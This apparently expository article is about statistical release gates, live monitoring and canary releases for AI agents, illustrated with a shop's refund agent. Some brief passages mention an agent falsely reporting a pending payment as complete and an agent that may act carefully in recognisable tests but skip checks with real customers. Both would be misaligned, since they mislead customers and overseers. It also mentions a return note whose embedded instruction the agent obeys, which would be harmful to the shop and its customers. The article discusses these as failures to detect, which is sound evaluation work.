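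The main weakness is that Zhang does not describe any repeat trials, so some tasks may have changed result by chance. By a rough calculation from the five runs of GLM-5.1 in the Explyt data, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ on about eight of the 32 tasks, with about four apparently broken and four apparently fixed. A gate that counted these changes as real would report that about 18% of the working tasks had broken.

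The agents in Zhang's experiment seem to have been much steadier. Accepted candidates broke only two to five tasks each, so chance can't easily explain the 28 that candidate 3 broke. Candidate 11 fixed two tasks and broke three, which could easily be chance. Before a gate counts a scenario as broken, it should run that scenario several more times on both versions.

### What a steady average hides

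The overall quality index in *AgentLens* varied little across the five GLM-5.1 runs, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. But half of the tasks, 16 of 32, passed in some runs and failed in others.

The index is steady partly because the formal checks are only one of its six parts. Based on the counts above, the share of tasks that pass these checks should have a standard deviation of about six points between identical runs. Dividing the share by six reduces its standard deviation to about one point.

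Averaging also shrinks real declines. If one of the six scores falls by ten points, the index falls by only 1.7. Two runs of the same agent could differ by about 2.6 points by chance, so a gate on the index would probably miss the decline.

Opposite changes can also cancel out, so a team that switches harnesses can get a very different product with almost the same index. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.2 in Explyt's own harness and 70.1 in Claude Code. In Claude Code it passed more of the formal checks (90.6%, compared with 81.2% in Explyt's harness), but its score for tool use was lower (58, compared with 83).

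A release gate should use the separate scores. Combining them into an index is useful for following a long-term trend or explaining progress to people who won't read a chart for each score.

### Separate limits for safety, cost and latency

If the refund agent sends money to the wrong person in even one trial, the shop should block the release once someone has confirmed the payment from the trace. This rule doesn't need a significance test, because the acceptable number of such payments is zero.

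Seeing no violations is much weaker evidence. An agent that pays the wrong person in 0.5% of conversations has a 37% chance of getting through 200 trials without doing so. At 1,000 conversations a day, it would make this mistake about five times daily. The shop should therefore write extra scenarios designed to provoke it.

Cost and latency (the time a customer waits) can get worse while success stays the same, as Qwen Code's token use did. Anthropic suggests recording turns, tool calls, tokens, and the time to the first and last token for each trial. Limits on these measures have to allow for how noisy each one is. In *AgentAssay*'s trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 142 tokens with a standard deviation of 31, and took an average of 2.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.8. With 200 trials per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about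 2% of the average for tokens and about 13% for time. A limit of 10% more tokens is therefore reasonable, but a 10% limit on average response time would often be exceeded by chance.

Those trials were very short, and longer runs probably vary more, so the shop should measure the variation in its own agent before it sets limits. It should also calculate cost per successful refund, because a version that gives up after one message is fast and cheap. A latency limit on the slowest 5% of conversations protects the customers who wait longest, although measuring the slowest 5% takes more trials than measuring the median.

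### Estimating the full score from a subset

Running fewer scenarios saves money but adds another source of error. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (September 2026), a study of Meta's analytics agent, measured this error on 574 past runs collected over 52 days. It used the first 287 runs to choose fixed subsets of scenarios and the other 287 to test them.

The last column below roughly converts the study's rank correlations into the share of pairs of runs that the fixed subset put in the same order as the full benchmark.

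| Questions run | Average error, fixed subset | Average error, random subset | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 points | 4.4 points | 85% |
| 100 | 2.7 points | 2.9 points | 89% |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | 93% |
| 300 | 1.0 point | 1.2 points | 94% |
| 400 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 97% |

The method was also fairly robust. On 299 runs of five other agent families, scores from the same 200 questions were off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for randomly chosen questions. Choosing the questions based on one day of past runs worked about as well as using four weeks.

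The researchers did not test release decisions, so these results don't show that a subset is enough to decide a release. The 93% for 200 questions covers pairs of runs from the whole test period, many of which probably had quite different scores. A release decision usually compares two similar versions, whose order is much easier to get wrong. The full score is also noisy, with a standard error of about 1.8 points if an agent passes 80% of 519 questions in single trials.

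A fixed subset also never tests the questions it leaves out. Suppose a change breaks three of the 519 questions. If the fixed subset contains none of the three, it will miss them on every run. A random sample of 200 would miss all three about 23% of the time, and three separate random samples would all miss them only about 1% of the time.

### When to block, warn or rerun

A gate's decision should depend on how large the fall could plausibly be as well as whether there was one. Suppose the shop will accept a fall of up to two points, and it measures a fall of four, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to eight. The gate should block the release if the whole interval is above two points and approve it if the whole interval is below two. This interval extends to both sides of two, so the shop needs more trials.

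*AgentAssay* includes a similar safeguard. It reports a regression only if the drop in score is statistically significant and larger than a preset minimum. It approves a version only if the test had enough power to detect such a drop. Without that condition, a team could get any change approved by running too few trials.

For the refund agent, reasonable rules would be:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
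| Any confirmed payment to the wrong person, or other forbidden action | Block |
| A scenario that always passed now fails at least once | Rerun it on both versions with new trials, and block if the decline is confirmed |
| The overall fall is clearly larger than the accepted limit | Block |
| The overall fall could be on either side of the limit | Add trials up to an agreed budget, then ask a person to decide |
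| Cost or latency is moderately above its limit | Warn |
| Cost or latency is far above its limit | Block until a person approves the increase |
| Many trials have no valid verdict | Find the cause, then rerun both versions |

The team should agree on these rules before it sees the results, and it should add the results of a rerun to the earlier evidence instead of replacing that evidence. If a gate catches a bad version 80% of the time and the team reruns the whole suite until it passes, the bad version has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts.

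The shop can also test the gate itself by comparing the current version with an identical copy 20 times. At the 5% level, this should produce about one false alarm. Many more would mean that the gate flags ordinary variation as a regression. The shop can then test deliberately damaged versions to see which faults the gate misses. One of them should have a narrow fault, such as refunding the whole order when the customer returns only one item.

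## What tests before release miss and live traffic shows

A gate can apply its rules correctly and still approve a version that harms customers, because it checks only the scenarios in the suite. Companies that sell monitoring tools therefore argue that a team has to run its agent in production to learn how it really fails. Anthropic agrees that monitoring catches problems that tests miss, but points out that those problems reach users before the team knows about them. The shop would rather catch a wrong refund in a test than after it reaches a customer, so it needs to know which failures can be found only in live traffic.

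### Which failures only production can reveal

In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a design for "closed-loop evaluations" in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Its example is an agent that refunds orders, and Microsoft lists three failures that live traces of such an agent often expose:

- The refund tool times out without reporting whether the payment went through, and the agent requests the refund again before checking.
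- The payment is still pending, but the agent tells the customer that it is complete.
- A customer's return note contains text that looks like an instruction, and the agent obeys it.

A team could test all three before release. It can make the shop's test payment service time out and include a hostile return note in a scenario. The team may need live traffic to think of such scenarios, though an engineer who knows payment systems could have predicted the timeout.

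People can also find unexpected failures before release. Gulf Air generated about 10,000 candidate questions for two agents that help staff analyse its operations, and generally ran selected questions in batches of 100. According to Microsoft, colleagues who approached the agent differently then documented problems that the original tests had missed. The agents went live on 9 November, but the account includes no results from live use.

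Tests can sometimes expose a change that happens after release without live traffic. In Guo and colleagues' pilot, a model provider's update made an agent's database queries worse, and the test suite traced the decline to the step that writes them. A scheduled run also exposed the race condition in *AgentLens*.

Some failures depend on the live system. One user of Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, reported on Microsoft's community site that a question appeared correctly in the test window but never in Teams, where employees used the agent. Other failures take time to appear. A bank may reject a refund several days after the agent confirms it, and a test with an invented bank account would not show how often that happens.

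### Scoring live conversations

Live scoring runs graders on real conversations after they end. The monitoring software stores every trace, scores some or all of them, and sends the worst to a person for review. Because grading happens after the conversation, it doesn't keep the customer waiting, but it also can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

Braintrust suggests scoring around 1% to 10% of conversations for busy applications and up to 100% for critical ones. Sampling makes rare faults slow to find. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and pays the wrong person in one of them, a 5% sample would include one such conversation every 20 days on average. By then, about 20 refunds would have gone to the wrong people. The shop should therefore run its coded checks on every payment and use sampling only for model judges.

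Even for judges, the time people spend reviewing flagged conversations may be a bigger constraint than the cost of model calls. Guo and colleagues put the cost of using a small model to judge every step of a trace at about $0.02, so the shop could judge all 1,000 conversations for about $20 a day. But if the judge wrongly flags 10% of sound conversations, someone has to read about 100 false alarms a day.

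Live grading is also harder because nobody has written down the correct outcome. In the Ortiz scenario, the shop knows she should receive $40 on her gift card. With a real customer, code can compare the refund with the order, but it can't tell whether the kettle was broken. Microsoft's live graders instead compare parts of the trace with each other, such as the agent's reply with the tool results, or its actions with its instructions. These comparisons can't detect a mistake in the instructions, such as an outdated refund limit.

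### Sorting failures by type and cause

Writing a separate live grader for every possible failure soon becomes unmanageable. Braintrust suggests instead writing short rules that combine its ready-made labels, such as one that flags every conversation in which a customer is unhappy during checkout.

This is an easy way to find conversations worth reading, but a customer's mood is a poor guide to whether a refund was correct. A customer who receives $70 for a $40 kettle will probably be delighted, while one whose late request the agent rightly refuses may be furious. The software also regenerates the labels daily, so a rule can stop matching without warning if the label it looks for is renamed.

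Other tools search for recurring behaviour that nobody has defined in advance. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) gives the example of a retail assistant that recommends changing an order before checking whether the order is eligible. Every tool call succeeds, so ordinary error monitoring would not detect the problem.

When a live score falls, Microsoft advises ruling out three other causes before changing the agent: a tool may be failing, the graders may have changed, or customers may be asking for different things. A change in what customers ask for can have a large effect. Suppose the agent succeeds in 98% of simple refunds and 70% of disputes. If disputes rise from 5% to 20% of conversations, the overall success rate falls from 96.6% to 92.4%, even though the agent handles each type of request as well as before.

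### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request, but only the old version's replies reach the customer. The new version's tools must not change anything real, so the shop would let it read orders but would redirect its refund requests to the test payment service. Engineers could then compare what the two versions did with the same request.

As with a replayed recording, the comparison becomes unreliable after the first reply, because the customer's next message responds only to what the old version said. Shadow runs are therefore suited to testing agents that complete a task from one request, or to comparing the next action at a given point in a conversation. The new version also needs its own copy of the records as they were before the old version paid the refund.

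The monitoring company Datadog had similar problems when it reran live investigations by Bits, its agent for diagnosing faults in software systems. The systems under investigation changed during the tests, and Datadog could not repeat an investigation once the underlying data had expired. So it built an offline system that replays realistic scenarios.

### Gradual release and rollback

A gradual release, also called a canary release, gives the new version to a small share of customers first. Microsoft's design has four steps:

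1. Artificial conversations confirm that the new version starts and can reach its tools.
2. The new version receives 5% of new conversations and later 25%, while the old version handles comparable ones.
3. The team waits for a minimum number of scored conversations, set in advance, and for the refunds to settle.
4. The team promotes the new version, keeps its share where it is, or returns new conversations to the old version.

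A crash or a surge in tool errors shows up almost immediately, and software can roll back the release without waiting for a person. A fall in quality takes longer to detect. Suppose the new version lowers the success rate from 98% to 94%. With 5% of the shop's traffic, it would handle 50 conversations a day. By the formula used for gates, an 80% chance of detecting the fall would require about 280 conversations, which would take nearly six days.

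A full release would collect enough conversations in less than half a day. The gradual release helps because results arrive late. If refunds take five days to settle, the fully released version would handle more than 5,000 conversations in the meantime and cause about 215 extra failures. The gradual release would take almost 11 days in total but cause only about 21 extra failures.

Gradual release is much less likely to catch rare faults. If the new version pays the wrong person once in 1,000 conversations, there is a 76% chance that 280 conversations will include no such payment.

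Rollback also restores only the software. In Microsoft's design, conversations that began on the new version stay there until they end or the team stops them, and someone has to correct the records that the new version changed. Microsoft recommends idempotency keys, identifiers that let a payment service recognise a repeated request and pay only once. These would prevent the double refund after a timeout but wouldn't recover money sent to the wrong card.

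### Randomised comparison of versions

A gradual release is mainly a safety measure, while a randomised experiment (an A/B test) estimates whether the new version is better for customers. *From traces to experiments*, by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva, describes how Datadog recommends running an A/B test. Before the test starts, the team names the change, the group of customers it should help, one main measure, and limits on other measures such as cost and response time. The team also decides when the test will stop, so that nobody ends it early because the first results look good.

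Software then assigns each customer to a version at random. Datadog's *Experiments* describes a system that always gives the same customer the same version. This matters for refunds because a customer may come back two days later about the same kettle. The experiment can measure cost, token use or a custom quality score from live traces, and can also use business records from the company's database.

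InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported the extension of production experimentation to agents in November. Datadog's documentation still lists the feature as a preview, and the figures in Virani and colleagues' example are illustrative, so neither source shows that teams using the feature release better agents.

Virani and colleagues advise using the same graders before and after release, which makes the scores easier to compare. But if a version's confident closing messages inflate the judge's scores in tests, they will probably do so in live traffic too. The shop's main measure should therefore be a result that the judge doesn't decide, such as how many customers have to contact it again about the same refund.

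Measuring such results takes a lot of traffic. To detect a fall in repeat contacts from 6% to 5%, the shop would need about 8,100 conversations per version. At 1,000 conversations a day across both versions, that takes just over 16 days, plus the time allowed for customers to contact the shop again. The table compares this method with the others.

| Method | What it detects best | How soon | Who bears the cost of errors |
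|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before release | Faults in known scenarios | Minutes to hours | The team, through model calls and delays |
| Live scoring | Unexpected requests and gradual decline | Minutes to a day after a scored conversation | Customers |
| Shadow run | Different actions on real requests | Hours to days | The team, which pays for a second run |
| Gradual release | Crashes and large falls in quality | Minutes for crashes, days for quality | A small share of customers |
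| Randomised comparison | Effects on what customers do afterwards | Days to weeks | Customers who get the worse version |
| Complaints | Serious faults that customers notice | Days to weeks | Customers |

### Whether test scores predict live results

When a version passes a release gate, the team is predicting that it will do well with customers. Virani and colleagues suggest comparing test graders' results with those of live experiments, so that after enough experiments a team can see which graders predicted the winner. They offer no data on how often graders predict correctly.

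A single company would need many experiments to find out how reliably its grader picks the live winner. If the grader picked correctly in 15 of 20 experiments, its true success rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so it might be little better than tossing a coin. These experiments would also leave out most versions that scored badly, because Virani and colleagues recommend experimenting only with versions that pass the offline tests.

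Test scores become less trustworthy the more a team uses them to choose between versions. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes Microsoft's Agent Optimizer, still in preview, which proposes new instructions, tool descriptions and models, then ranks the candidates by score. Part of the winner's lead may come from luck or quirks of the scenarios. Microsoft therefore keeps a separate suite for the release decision, hides it from the optimizer, and recommends regularly adding fresh live cases to it. An engineer still has to review the change. Barnes and colleagues similarly found that none of the release-pipeline agents they examined could change approval gates or rollback thresholds without a person's consent.

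Test scores could also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. The shop's scenarios contain many clues. Every conversation takes place on 20 May, and each customer has one order and one clearly defined problem. An agent might check identity in every trial but skip the check with some real customers. A gate that compares two versions wouldn't detect this if both versions did it.

The shop could test for this by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in such clues. One version of the Ortiz scenario would keep the invented date and sparse records, and the other a current date and a realistic order history. If the agent checks identity more often in the obvious test, the suite overstates how careful the agent is. Comparing tests with live conversations is less conclusive, because real customers also write differently and ask for different things. Finding no difference wouldn't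 rule out recognition, since the model might be responding to clues in both versions.

### What a four-month pilot found

The pilot of *AgentEval* provides some field evidence on gates. Three engineering teams used the system while developing their agents, from September 2025 to January 2026. Guo and colleagues report 342 evaluation runs and 12,847 graded traces. Of the 23 alerts, eight were genuine and 12 were borderline, so between 35% and 87% were correct, depending on how many of the borderline alerts are counted as genuine.

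Tests can reveal declines that don't show up in live averages. In one case, a change to a document-processing agent raised its average performance by two points but lowered its performance on long documents by 11 points. Live monitoring of the average would have shown an improvement, but a set of difficult cases exposed the decline.

The teams may well have become faster at finding the cause of a failure, but we can't tell from the data by how much. The most striking result, a fall in the median time from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, compares two different measurements. The 4.2 hours comes from 12 engineers' recollections of 47 incidents and may include time spent on meetings and messages. The 22 minutes comes from logs of 156 events and runs from the alert to the first code change, which may leave out the initial investigation. There were only 23 regression alerts, so most of the 156 events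 must have been something else.

Failure rates also fell, from 31% to 18% for the customer-service agent and from 27% to 15% for the data-analysis agent. For customer service, eight of the 13 points came from fixing a single bug that the pipeline helped to find. The bug cut short the policy text, much like the one behind Ortiz's refund to the wrong card. But Guo and colleagues measured these rates on the evaluation suite, where one would expect fewer failures after engineers fix the ones found there. They don't report how often the agents failed with real users.

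The pilot also had no control group. The teams were developing their agents throughout, so better models, more experience or the extra attention could have produced some of the gains. Guo and colleagues also don't count the faults that passed the tests and reached users, so the eight genuine alerts could represent nearly all the harmful changes or a small fraction of them. Setting up each new workflow took 20 to 30 hours, and without a comparison it's hard to say how much a team benefits from that work.

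### Comparing releases with and without a gate

A better study would run the gate on every proposed change but release some of the changes it blocks. It would always block changes that cause confirmed payments to the wrong person or other serious harm. It would release a random half of the other blocked changes to 5% of customers, with the old version running alongside and a rollback ready. Borderline alerts like the 12 in the pilot would be ideal cases to test this way.

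Reviewers who didn't know the gate's verdicts would then grade live conversations from both versions. The gate would have prevented harm if the blocked changes did worse than the old version, but only caused delay if they did just as well. Grading the approved changes the same way would show how many faults the gate missed.

Three teams would be too few to estimate the share of harmful releases to within ten percentage points, which would take about 96 releases. At the pilot's rate of 23 alerts in four months, half of the alerts would provide about three releases a month, so reaching 96 would take nearly three years. Thirty similar teams could do it in a little over three months.

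This design would still not measure how a gate changes the way engineers work. In the pilot, teams that adopted the short smoke tests ran 3.4 times as many evaluations. A team with a gate might also become careless because it expects the gate to catch mistakes. To measure these effects, researchers could pair teams with similar traffic and types of agent, then randomly choose which team in each pair gets a gate first. Both teams would keep the same live monitoring. After six months, researchers would compare harmful errors per 1,000 conversations, the time from a proposed change to its release, and the hours spent maintaining the tests.
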